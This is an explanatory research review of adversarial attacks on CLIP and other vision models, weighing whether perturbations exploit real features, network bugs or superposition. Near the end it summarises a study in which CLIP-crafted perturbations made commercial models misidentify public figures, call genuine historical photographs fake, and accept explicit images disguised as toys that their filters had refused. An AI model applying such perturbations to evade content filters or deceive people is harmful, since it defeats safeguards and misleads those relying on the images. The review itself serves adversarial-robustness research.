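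Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial images exploit useful features, only that some do, and that removing the other weaknesses would therefore not make a network safe. Both sides agree that both kinds of attack exist, so a successful attack on CLIP is not evidence that the perturbation contains deer-related content, even if such content is available. An ordinary attack on CLIP has no term like the second one in Nakkiran's loss, so it can use real features, and probably does where they are the quickest way to change the output, but it can equally use the other weaknesses.

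### Do the features help other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help a classifier without being informative more broadly. If someone stamps the same small mark on every training picture of a deer, the mark will predict the label "deer" but contains no information about deer. They propose that a truly useful feature should help many kinds of training, including methods that use no labels.

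They built two sets of training images with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. For each original photograph, they took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations in a classifier's last internal layer as the original did. They then gave the altered image the original's label. For the robust set, they used an adversarially trained classifier and did not limit the size of the change, so the original's content is visible in the altered image. For the non-robust set, they used an ordinary classifier and allowed only small changes, so the altered images still look like the starting images.

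Li and colleagues then trained networks on each set with several methods, including three that use no labels. One of the three was SimCLR, a contrastive method that compares images only with images. It makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture, and trains an encoder to give those two copies similar embeddings and copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on top of the encoder, using the same images and their labels, and tested it on natural photographs. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on natural photographs, and called the result relative usefulness.

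| Training method and dataset | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| SimCLR, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion model (learns to remove noise), Tiny-ImageNet | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Training with labels, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.880 | 0.645 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts suited to one training method, not "real" features. The drop for SimCLR on Tiny-ImageNet is severe. The relative usefulness of 0.433 on CIFAR-10 is low but not negligible, since guessing among ten classes would give somewhat more than 0.1.

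But the comparison puts the non-robust set at a disadvantage. Its images are ordinary photographs with a faint perturbation. When a network trains with labels, only the perturbation predicts the label, so the network must learn it to fit the data. SimCLR trains without labels and can distinguish the images by their visible content, and its cropping and recolouring may reduce its reliance on faint patterns. Little in the training then pushes the encoder to represent the perturbation, and the linear classifier cannot recover what the encoder leaves out. The non-robust set would therefore score low even if the perturbation's pattern occurred in every real photograph of the class.

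Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem in an additional experiment that starts from random noise instead of photographs, so no visible content competes with the perturbation. They took non-robust features from a contrastive model rather than a classifier. Contrastive training on these images reached 60.0% on CIFAR-10, while training with labels reached 18.7% and the other two methods did no better than 14%. This is good evidence that the features depend on the method of training, since they largely fail to help a supervised classifier. It also counts against the idea that fragile features exist only in supervised learning, since contrastive models evidently have their own.

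Part of the difference between methods comes from the form of the attack. When Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive model with SimCLR's full training loss, the accuracy of a classifier built on the model fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack that pushed each image's embedding away from its original position cut accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the separation between methods "is not absolute".

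CLIP is not one of these methods, but its training falls between SimCLR's and a supervised classifier's. Its loss is contrastive, but it compares images with captions, which often name what the picture shows. A faint pattern that predicts the word "deer" helps CLIP match an image to its caption, whereas the pattern helps SimCLR only if it helps match two copies of the same picture. CLIP may therefore learn many of the same fragile features as a supervised classifier, or a different set that suits captions. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reports that one-step adversarial images made with other models barely affected CLIP. That would fit a different set of features, though one-step attacks are weak.

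### Separating features from bugs

The experiments so far give results only for whole sets of attacked images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure for single images. They distinguish attacks that manipulate predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network.

They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' output probabilities. If an attack changes a real feature of the data, the copies should react to it too, because they have probably learned the same feature. For an original image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the measure is

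$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\bar p(x),\,\bar p(x')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[JS\big(\bar p(x_1),\,\bar p(x_2)\big)\big]}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the list of averaged probabilities, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical lists and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between natural photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the source and target classes. A value near zero means the attack barely changed the copies' predictions, which marks it as a bug. A value of 1 means the attack changed their predictions as much as replacing a photograph of an aeroplane with one of a deer.

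The table shows the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.10, the loosest of three thresholds that Crawford and colleagues used to identify bugs.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common when the budget is small and almost disappear when it is large. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, but that attacks tend to use features once the budget is large enough. With the strictest threshold, 0.01, the share of bugs at 1/255 is much lower (23.1%), so many of the attacks fall between the two types. Crawford and colleagues expect such a continuum.

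To check the measure, they repeated the relabelling experiment with ordinary attacks and with Nakkiran's method. Accuracy in the random version was 62.0% with ordinary attacks and 11.3% with Nakkiran's method. In the shifted version, it was 33.4% and 7.8%. The 11.3% is especially informative because random targets remove any misleading link with the true class. It is close to guessing, so the perturbations held almost no usable information about the target.

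Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images at random, as they had done with the training images. After these changes, 95.1% of images from ordinary attacks at 16/255 kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the images made with Nakkiran's method did so, and 85.7% went back to the true class. In these networks, then, whether a perturbation survives such changes is some evidence of what it represents. By this test, the attacked ImageBind images whose embeddings changed greatly when mirrored would look more like bugs. But the test depends on which changes were used in training, and a model trained without mirrored copies might also lose a real but fragile feature when the picture is flipped.

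Bugs also differ from features in that the loss has a sharp minimum around the attacked image, so small random changes to the pixels quickly undo the attack. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that finds weights where small changes barely affect the loss, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to manipulate features stayed at about 3.3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to 13/255. Because sharpness-aware minimisation reduced bugs without making features more robust, there is good reason to think the two are distinct weaknesses.

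The measure still assumes that separate copies of a network share features but not bugs. A real pattern that only one copy had learned would count as a bug. Conversely, if training on the same data makes the same unrelated concepts overlap in every copy, an attack that exploits the overlaps would count as manipulating a feature.

### The missing experiment on CLIP

No one seems to have published the relabelling experiment on a model that matches images with text. The closest work aims to protect personal photographs by altering them so that a model trained on them learns little. Nakkiran pointed out how this protection is related to relabelling. If an attack adds deer patterns to every picture of a cat but the pictures keep their true label, a network trained on them may learn that deer patterns mean "cat" and then label real deer as cats. He calculated from the results of Ilyas and colleagues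 that an attacker could make a CIFAR-10 network give the wrong class in this systematic way 43.7% of the time.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, tried to apply this kind of protection to CLIP's training on images and captions. They did not use targeted attacks, because a caption has no obvious alternative to serve as the target. Their untargeted version, which pushed each image away from its own caption, protected the data poorly. They think this is because captions differ from picture to picture, so the perturbations point in different directions. In a classifier, perturbations for images with the same label tend to share a direction, which a network can easily learn.

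This failure is weak evidence against fragile features in CLIP, since an untargeted attack adds no consistent pattern of any one class. The protection worked much better when Liu and colleagues also put a short string of optimised words in front of the captions. That isn't evidence for fragile features either, because the model learned an artificial link between the noise and the added words, which need not exist in natural photographs. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) used CLIP to design noise that spoils photographs for training other networks. It made the noise for clusters of similar images, and a network can learn to rely on such noise even if it resembles nothing in real photographs. An experimenter could instead use written class descriptions as targets, for example by perturbing a photograph towards "a photo of a deer" and then using that phrase as its caption.

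The result of such an experiment may depend heavily on the budget. Attacks on CLIP succeed at 1/255, and at that budget bugs made up most of the successful attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. But 1/255 isn't an equivalent budget for the two networks. The CIFAR-10 network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, whereas CLIP classified almost none. CLIP also receives 150,528 colour values instead of 3,072. If the invented example were scaled up by that ratio, with the same pattern and variation per value, the pattern's contribution would grow 49-fold and the random part only sevenfold. A pattern much too faint to see could then be very informative, and changing each value by one level would still be enough to reverse it. CLIP's weakness at 1/255 could therefore come from fragile features, bugs or both.

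## What changes inside the image encoder during an attack?

CLIP can label an altered picture "deer" because of fragile features, bugs or a genuine likeness to deer, and the image encoder may process the picture differently in each case. The encoder works in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer's activations become the embedding. A rewording test measures only that embedding. If the whole network processes an altered picture of an aeroplane as it would a picture of a deer, activations typical of real deer should also appear in earlier layers.

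### Neurons that respond to a concept

A neuron is a single number in a layer's activations. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to one subject in many forms. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron near the end of the image encoder that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". They call such neurons multimodal. They sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% had no clear interpretation.

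These neurons are useful for classification. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes an ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five answers for 56.4% of the images.

An attacker can therefore fool CLIP by activating a concept, for example with written text. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP label it a piggy bank. In a larger test, Goh and colleagues printed the word "trash" on ImageNet photographs and changed the label to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases.

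Such attacks work because the same neurons respond to written words in ordinary pictures. A faint change to the pixels contains no dollar signs, so it need not work through the finance neuron at all. To see what else it could do, suppose that the match between an image and a text $c$ is a weighted sum over the neurons in a late layer, which is roughly how Goh and colleagues analyse CLIP:

$$s\approx\sum_i w_i(c)\,x_i$$

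Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i(c)$ is the weight the text gives it. Suppose "a photo of a deer" gives a weight of 1 to a deer neuron and 0.05 to each of 2,000 other neurons. Raising the deer neuron by 5 adds 5 to the score. Raising each of the others by 0.05 also adds 5, because $2{,}000\times0.05\times0.05=5$. An attack that changed every neuron in proportion to its weight would get five sixths of its effect from the 2,000 small changes and one sixth from the deer neuron.

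Both kinds of change produce the label "deer", but they may not work equally well with other wordings. "Stag" and "an animal with antlers" would presumably also give the deer neuron a large weight, but their small weights on the other neurons might be quite different from those for "deer". Strong activation of the deer neuron would therefore be evidence for the concept hypothesis, provided that real deer activate it about as strongly.

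Single neurons are an imperfect guide, though. Goh and colleagues warn that the term "concept neurons" could lead people to read too much into them, and prefer to compare them to topics. The neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds to Mike Pence, but more weakly. A "deer" neuron might respond to forests or hunting too. Not every concept has its own neuron, either. OpenAI's researchers note that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They think the information lies in some combination of neurons. If so, an attack could add a concept without strongly activating any one of them.

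### Where in the network the change appears

A linear probe looks for a concept across a whole layer. It is a small classifier that takes the layer's activations $h$ and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training on labelled pictures sets the probe's weights $u$ and constant $b$, while the network under study stays fixed. A separate probe for each layer can show where a concept becomes detectable and where an attack changes it.

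In an exploratory experiment on CLIP, researchers labelled photographs of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables by colour, shape and background, and trained probes to predict these labels from layers of the image encoder. They then attacked a picture of a lemon until a classifier built on the encoder labelled it a tomato. In the last layer, the probability of "ovaloid", the lemon's shape, gradually fell, and the probability of "sphere", the tomato's shape, rose. The probability of "sphere" did not change in the first and middle layers. When the target was a banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the probability of "yellow" stayed the same in every layer they tested.

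This is close to what the concept hypothesis predicts for the last layer. The attack changed the shape that distinguishes a lemon from a tomato, but not a colour that lemons and bananas share. But the probes may not measure the properties they are named after. A fruit's class largely determines its shape, so a probe could learn "sphere" by recognising tomatoes and other round fruit. The probe's "sphere" probability would then rise with the tomato label even if the attack added nothing round. The researchers had limited confidence in the probes and show only a few examples.

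The lack of change in the earlier layers is also hard to interpret, because the "sphere" and "stem" probes worked better in later layers even on unattacked pictures. If the early layers don't clearly represent a sphere in a photograph of a real tomato, no attack could make one appear there.

The ordinary classifiers that Fort and Lakshminarayanan studied are a better comparison, because their intermediate layers already contain enough information to predict the class. When an attack made such a network label a dog as a car, most of the features in those layers remained dog-like. A photograph of a real car should produce car-like features there, so the two images differ inside the network even though they receive the same label.

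The change comes late partly because a small perturbation can grow from layer to layer. Suppose it amounts to 1% of the image, and each of twelve layers increases its relative size by a factor of 1.4. It would amount to about 7.5% of the activations after six layers and 57% after twelve, so a probe halfway through the network would still detect mostly the original image.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, found growth of this kind in five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They compared each image's activations before and after a targeted attack. The cosine similarity between the two fell faster and faster with depth, to close to 0.2 in the last layers of two networks. These networks learned from labels rather than captions, but CLIP's image encoder also has many layers, and attacks on it also target only the output.

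This evidence counts against the strongest form of the concept hypothesis, in which the network represents an attacked image like the target class throughout its layers, but not against the claim that the final embedding resembles the target.

### A defence that uses the earlier layers

If the earlier layers still represent a dog, a network could use them to choose a label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this idea. They added a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the classifiers' scores with a procedure called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is the median of the results, or the score at some other fixed rank, so that one badly fooled layer cannot determine the label. The network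 also received each image at several resolutions, with random noise added.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reports about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under a standard set of attacks at 8/255 and without adversarial training. An attacker has to affect many of the network's layers consistently to fool it, and the paper's hypothesis was that this would require changes people can interpret. Optimising a blank picture towards a class produced an image that looked like that class.

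The defence is much weaker than these figures suggest. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the public code and obtained similar results with the standard attacks. Stronger attacks at the same perturbation budget cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These results correct an earlier version of the report, in which Fort found a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large.

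The original attacks had failed largely because CrossMax and the random noise made the gradients misleading. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked this version of the network, and used the resulting images against the full defence. They also averaged the gradient over many runs, so the noise largely cancelled out.

An ordinary attack's loss depends only on the final answer, so it does not target the dog-like intermediate features. Zhang and colleagues found that when the loss includes predictions from several layers, a small perturbation can change the combined answer too. The earlier layers are evidently not a reliable record of what the picture shows. However, the study did not measure each layer separately, so the original observation about ordinary attacks stands.

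Some of the successful perturbations were clearly interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. So even an attack that has to fool predictions from many layers does not always need to add something people would recognise as the target.

### Directions that depend on the target class

If attacks add a target concept, then a lemon, a zebra and a fire truck should all change in a similar way when the target is "taxi". Mikriukov and colleagues tested this with eight ImageNet classes, 50 images of each, three main attack methods and the five networks, which gave 42,000 attacked images. For a late layer $L$ with activations $f_L$, they calculated the change

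$$\Delta_L=f_L(x+\delta)-f_L(x)$$

and looked for a few directions that together account for most of the changes across a set of images. They extracted three such directions for each combination of source class, target class and attack method.

Mikriukov and colleagues then moved the activations of unattacked images along one direction at a time. In each case they show, at least one of the three directions lowered the probability of the source class and raised that of the target, although more slowly than the whole change did. Attacks towards "taxi" on one network gave 63 directions, three for each combination of seven source classes and three attack methods. These included two groups of roughly 20 similar directions, and both groups had directions from attacks on vehicles, animals and fruit. They conclude that the directions depend mainly on the target class and hardly on the source.

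That is what the concept hypothesis predicts, but some similarity would arise without any concept. An attack has to raise the target's score and lower the source's, so in the simplest case it moves the activations along the difference between two class directions. Suppose the directions for taxi, zebra and orange, $w_T$, $w_Z$ and $w_O$, all have length one and are perpendicular. Then

$$\cos(w_T-w_Z,\;w_T-w_O)=\frac{w_T\cdot w_T}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

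Two attacks that share nothing except their target already have a cosine similarity of 0.5, however they achieve the change.

The method probably increased the similarity further. It can't handle negative numbers, so Mikriukov and colleagues set every decrease in activation to zero before looking for directions. Removing the features of a zebra mostly lowers activations, so ignoring the decreases would hide much of the dependence on the source class.

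Those decreases may be an important part of an attack, because an image can stop looking like an aeroplane without starting to look much like a bird. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) uses a tool that measures the strength of concepts in an image to compare CIFAR-10 aeroplanes before and after a one-step attack towards "bird". The strengths of "body" and "sky" changed more than those of other concepts, and attention to the word "airplane" fell in both examples the paper shows.

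Mikriukov and colleagues also use "concept" for any recurring direction, whether or not people can interpret it. When they made models misclassify fire trucks as taxis, one strong attack introduced a direction they could not interpret at all. To test whether the shared directions support the concept hypothesis, they would need to compare those directions with the activations of real taxis. A direction that separates real taxis from other vehicles would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than one that occurs only in attacked images.

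### How overlapping concepts shape an attack

Interference may instead explain why an attack has a consistent direction. In superposition, a network's reading for one concept also includes small contributions from every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it. Stevinson and colleagues worked out the form of the best attack on such a network.

Their simplest network receives a list of values, each of which is evidence for one class. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input $x$ into a shorter list $h=W_e x$ and calculates each class's score as $z_c=w_c\cdot h$. There are fewer numbers in $h$ than classes, so the vectors $w_c$ have to overlap. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's lead over the source by

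$$(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}})\cdot W_e\,\delta$$

For a perturbation of a given overall size, this is largest when

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}})$$

This is their Proposition 1. If $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores input value $i$, the best attack changes that value in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_{\text{target}}-w_{\text{source}})$. An input value that is evidence for an unrelated class will also change if its direction overlaps with this difference.

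An example in their appendix has three classes and two dimensions. The source class has direction $(1,0)$, the target class has $(0,1)$, and the third class has two possible directions. The table shows the relative change in the evidence for each class.

| Direction of the third class | Source evidence | Target evidence | Third-class evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.71,\,0.71)$ | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| $(0.71,\,-0.71)$ | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

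In the first network, the attack does not change the evidence for the third class, which is neither the source nor the target. In the second, it changes that evidence more than the evidence for any other class. Each change contributes to the target's lead in proportion to its square, so the change to the third class accounts for half of the attack's effect. That part of the perturbation would look irrelevant to someone who could see only the input.

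Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of zero. An attack that only estimates gradients from the network's outputs was also fairly close to the formula, with similarities of 0.86 and 0.79 in the two larger networks.

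This agreement alone is not strong evidence for interference, because in a linear network the formula gives the gradient of the target's lead. Projected gradient descent follows gradients, so the two should agree whether or not the directions overlap. Better evidence comes from varying the overlap. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

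A similar formula holds for small perturbations of CLIP. The matrix $J(x)$ of derivatives takes the place of $W_e$, and the prompt embeddings take the place of the class vectors:

$$\delta\propto J(x)^{\top}(t_{\text{deer}}-t_{\text{airplane}})$$

It describes the most efficient small perturbation, whether that perturbation consists of deer-like patterns, fragile features or interference. A large contribution from concepts unrelated to either class would distinguish interference from the other two.

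### Overlaps that separate networks share

Interference can also explain why one attack fools several networks. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together changes neither their overlaps nor the best attack on the input. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks with similar overlaps, and tested this by varying the training data.

When evidence for different classes occurred independently, each new network arranged the classes differently, and attacks on one network succeeded on another only 5% of the time. The rate was 33% when classes tended to occur in pairs. When all the classes formed a cycle in which each tended to occur with its neighbours, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and the rate rose to 98%.

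An attack can therefore fool several networks without using a real feature of the target. This makes the measure Crawford and colleagues used to tell features from bugs less reliable.

There is some evidence of the same mechanism in image classifiers. The overlaps predicted an attack's side effects best in the CIFAR-10 networks with the narrowest layer, but those networks also classified unaltered images poorly, which might have distorted the comparison. ResNet-50, a different type of network, had 94.5% accuracy even when the layer had only two dimensions, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened to ten.

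Other results from the same experiments suggest that overlap between classes at the output was not the main weakness. As the narrow layer widened, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. If overlap had caused most of the vulnerability, reducing it this much should have raised accuracy under attack far more.

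Stevinson and colleagues instead argue from these figures that a general lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability to attack, because accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or noise, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range. Their argument still allows for a weakness elsewhere, including interference in earlier layers, where they did not measure the overlaps. They also accept that an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

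Superposition would help CLIP, because its embeddings of a few hundred numbers have to distinguish many thousands of subjects. But the directions that represent its concepts are not known in advance, so we have to find them before we can measure interference inside its image encoder.

### Sparse features in ordinary CLIP images

A sparse autoencoder can find such directions without labels. It rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a sum

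$$h\approx b+\sum_j f_j(h)\,n_j$$

where each $n_j$ is a direction of length one, $f_j(h)$ is the strength of that feature and $b$ is a constant. There are many more features than activations. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises large total strength, so most features have a strength of zero for any one image. People then look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it responds to.

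Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP image encoder. They found features for blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and pictures that contain writing. They also set one feature at a time to a high strength and measured how CLIP's probabilities for thousands of words changed. One feature strongly raised the probability of "dragon".

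Most features did not have such clear effects. Of the 12,000 features that Joseph and colleagues tested in the last layer, 1,322 had a strong and fairly specific effect, and about 100 of those could direct all the probability to a single concept. Many others had little effect or spread it across hundreds of words. They suggest that some features may work only in combination, or may represent something that their vocabulary has no word for. If an attack activated such a feature, the feature's role would be hard to name.

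This version of CLIP divides an image into patches. Although the features are called sparse, each patch of an ordinary image typically activates 300 to 700 of them. An attack could therefore make many small changes that are hard to notice among the features already active.

### Sparse features in attacked CLIP images

Stevinson and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders of this kind to examine attacked images, in an appendix they describe as preliminary. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 49,152 possible features. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images, using an attack budget of 0.02, about 5/255.

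First, they checked whether the autoencoder removed the attack. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and counted how often CLIP gave the true label.

| Image | No reconstruction | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
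| Original with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The attack remained almost fully effective after reconstruction at layers 2, 5 and 8. At layer 11, reconstruction restored the true label for 11% of the attacked images, but it also made 14% of the original images lose theirs, so it was less accurate there in general.

The attack survives reconstruction by an autoencoder that learned its features from ordinary images, so combinations of those features can largely reproduce whatever part of the perturbation fools CLIP. That counts against the idea that an attack works entirely through activations that ordinary features cannot express. But the evidence is limited, since a dictionary with 64 times as many features as activations can represent many different patterns. The test also measures only how often CLIP predicts the true label, so it doesn't show whether a reconstructed image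 kept the same wrong label.

Next, they compared the features that were active in the original, attacked and noisy images. They counted the active features, measured their average strength and calculated the overlap between images. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in two images, one of their measures is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an original image activates 500 features, and the attack switches off 100 of them and switches on 100 others. The two sets share 400 features out of 600, so the measure is 0.67. It would be 0.67 whether the new features respond to antlers or to teapots.

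These comparisons therefore cannot show whether an attack activates the target concept's features. That would require finding the features that are active in real photographs of the target and checking whether they are also active in the attacked images. Switching those features off and classifying the attacked images again could test whether the attack depends on them.

Even a clear response from a deer feature could come from interference. In the earlier example, an attack raises 100 unrelated concepts by 0.1 each, and their overlaps raise the reading for "deer" by 0.5. An autoencoder that measures activations along the deer direction could then show an active deer feature. If the 100 directions are perpendicular to one another, their combined change has a length of $\sqrt{100\times0.1^2}=1$. The deer direction accounts for only $0.5^2$, or 25%, of the squared length of that change, and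 the other 75% is perpendicular to it.

A real deer would also activate features for things like fur, legs and grass, so the two images should differ in the remaining 75%. A modest number of features that usually occur with deer should explain most of that remainder in the photograph, while in the attacked image it would consist of many weak, unrelated features. Later layers that use only the deer direction would respond the same way to both images, but layers that also use the other directions might not.

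## Do other models and people see the target class too?

It is hard to tell from CLIP's image encoder alone whether it is responding to a real deer feature or to many small effects that add up to the same output. Other models and people provide another test. If an altered picture of an aeroplane contains something that deer have in common, a separately trained model should respond to it too, and perhaps people should as well. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the model or person shares with CLIP.

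### One pattern for many classifiers

An attack transfers between models if an image altered to fool one model also fools another. UnivIntruder, the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, uses CLIP to produce a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every picture. The attack transfers unusually well. The researchers needed only the target word, the names of the other classes, a public copy of CLIP and a collection of unrelated photographs. They tested the patterns on 85 classifiers not used to make them.

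With a budget of 32/255, the pattern for "ship" made CIFAR-10 classifiers label 96.5% of images "ship" on average. A pattern for "bicycle" worked on 94.5% of images with CIFAR-100 classifiers, and one for "hen" worked on 67.1% with ImageNet classifiers, which have 1,000 classes. "Hen" was among the ImageNet classifiers' top five predictions for 95.4% of images.

The ImageNet result is good evidence that a perturbation can carry some information about its target. The researchers removed all of ImageNet's classes from the photographs they used to make the perturbation, so its information about hens must have come from CLIP. The classifiers learned about hens separately, from labelled photographs without captions.

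The systems also answered with classes related to the target. In one example, the researchers added the "hen" pattern to a photograph of a squirrel monkey behind wire mesh. An ImageNet classifier gave "hen" a probability of 35% and "partridge" 26%. Google's image search returned a Wyandotte, a breed of chicken, and Baidu's returned a junglefowl. Across 100 photographs at 16/255, each of four search services returned the exact target more than 40% of the time. Including similar objects and related classes raised the rates to between 53% and 84%.

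The researchers also asked three chat models what the altered photographs showed. The table gives the share of each kind of answer.

| What the answer mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Source and target | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the target as an unnatural transparent layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the source | 16% | 20% | 18% |
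| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |

GPT-4o mentioned both the source and the target (a hen) in 62% of its answers, so the attack usually added the hen without hiding what was already there. Some answers described a transparent layer, which suggests that the pattern resembles a faint picture of the target laid over the photograph.

These perturbations are very different from Fort's, however. An ordinary attack fits its perturbation to one picture, and that perturbation may fail on another. A universal pattern has to work on thousands of pictures, so the optimisation discards anything specific to one of them. It also needs a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 71.1% at 16/255, while ordinary attacks on CLIP succeed at 1/255.

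UnivIntruder also randomly rotates, shifts and partly covers the pictures while it optimises the pattern. Without these changes, its success rate on four groups of ImageNet classifiers fell from 63–85% to 0.4–11.5%. An ordinary attack includes no such changes, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well Fort's images would work on other models. They are only a rough guide, because they still come from universal patterns.

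Success also fell, to between 14% and 25%, when the attack only raised the similarity to the target and ignored the other classes. Such attacks on CLIP tend to move an image along the modality gap. This movement would not help fool an ordinary classifier, which has no text embeddings and therefore no such gap.

Adversarially trained classifiers resisted the patterns fairly well. Thirteen of them, trained on CIFAR-10, classified 15% to 30% of the images as the target class and 56% to 64% as the true class. Such classifiers rely less on fragile features, so much of the patterns' effect on ordinary classifiers probably came from fragile features. But the target rate was far higher than for unaltered images, about 1% of which ordinary classifiers labeled as the target, so the patterns also contained some robust features.

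### Commercial systems

Those chat models are now several generations old. In 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They used a standard attack on several public CLIP models at once, usually with a budget of 8/255, and had no access to the commercial systems' weights.

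One experiment used photographs of ten public figures. Each person's photograph was altered separately to match photographs of each of the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. Of the four models willing to name the people, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the target least often, in 22% of cases, and Grok 4.2 most often, in 54%. The four models failed to name the person in the original photograph in 84% to 96% of cases.

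The images must have carried information about the target, because a model that just could not recognise the altered face would rarely name the one person the attacker had chosen. But in many cases the model named neither person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding an identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the count of hidden identities would also include any cases where the model could not recognise the original photograph. Success also depended heavily on whether the two people shared attributes such as gender and race.

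In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of famous historical events to match the text "fake news", then asked six models whether the photographs were authentic. The models called the events fake in 38% to 100% of trials. This resembles wording transfer, because the models expressed the idea in their own words. But a model might also call a photograph fake because the perturbation looks like editing. Perturbing the photographs towards an unrelated phrase would be a useful control.

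One part of a system can also respond to the target while another part still responds to the source. Zhang and colleagues altered explicit photographs to match pictures of toys. Image-editing systems had refused to turn the originals into cartoons, but they accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, and the resulting cartoons still showed the explicit content. The perturbation evidently changed how the systems judged the request, but it did not make every part of them process the photograph as a picture of a toy.

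### What transfer between models can show

Two models may respond to the same perturbation because they share a concept, but also because they share a flaw. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make the conditions for transfer precise. They compare two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation and $w$ is a list of weights. The second replaces $\phi(x)$ with $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $w$ with $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two replacements cancel:

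$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

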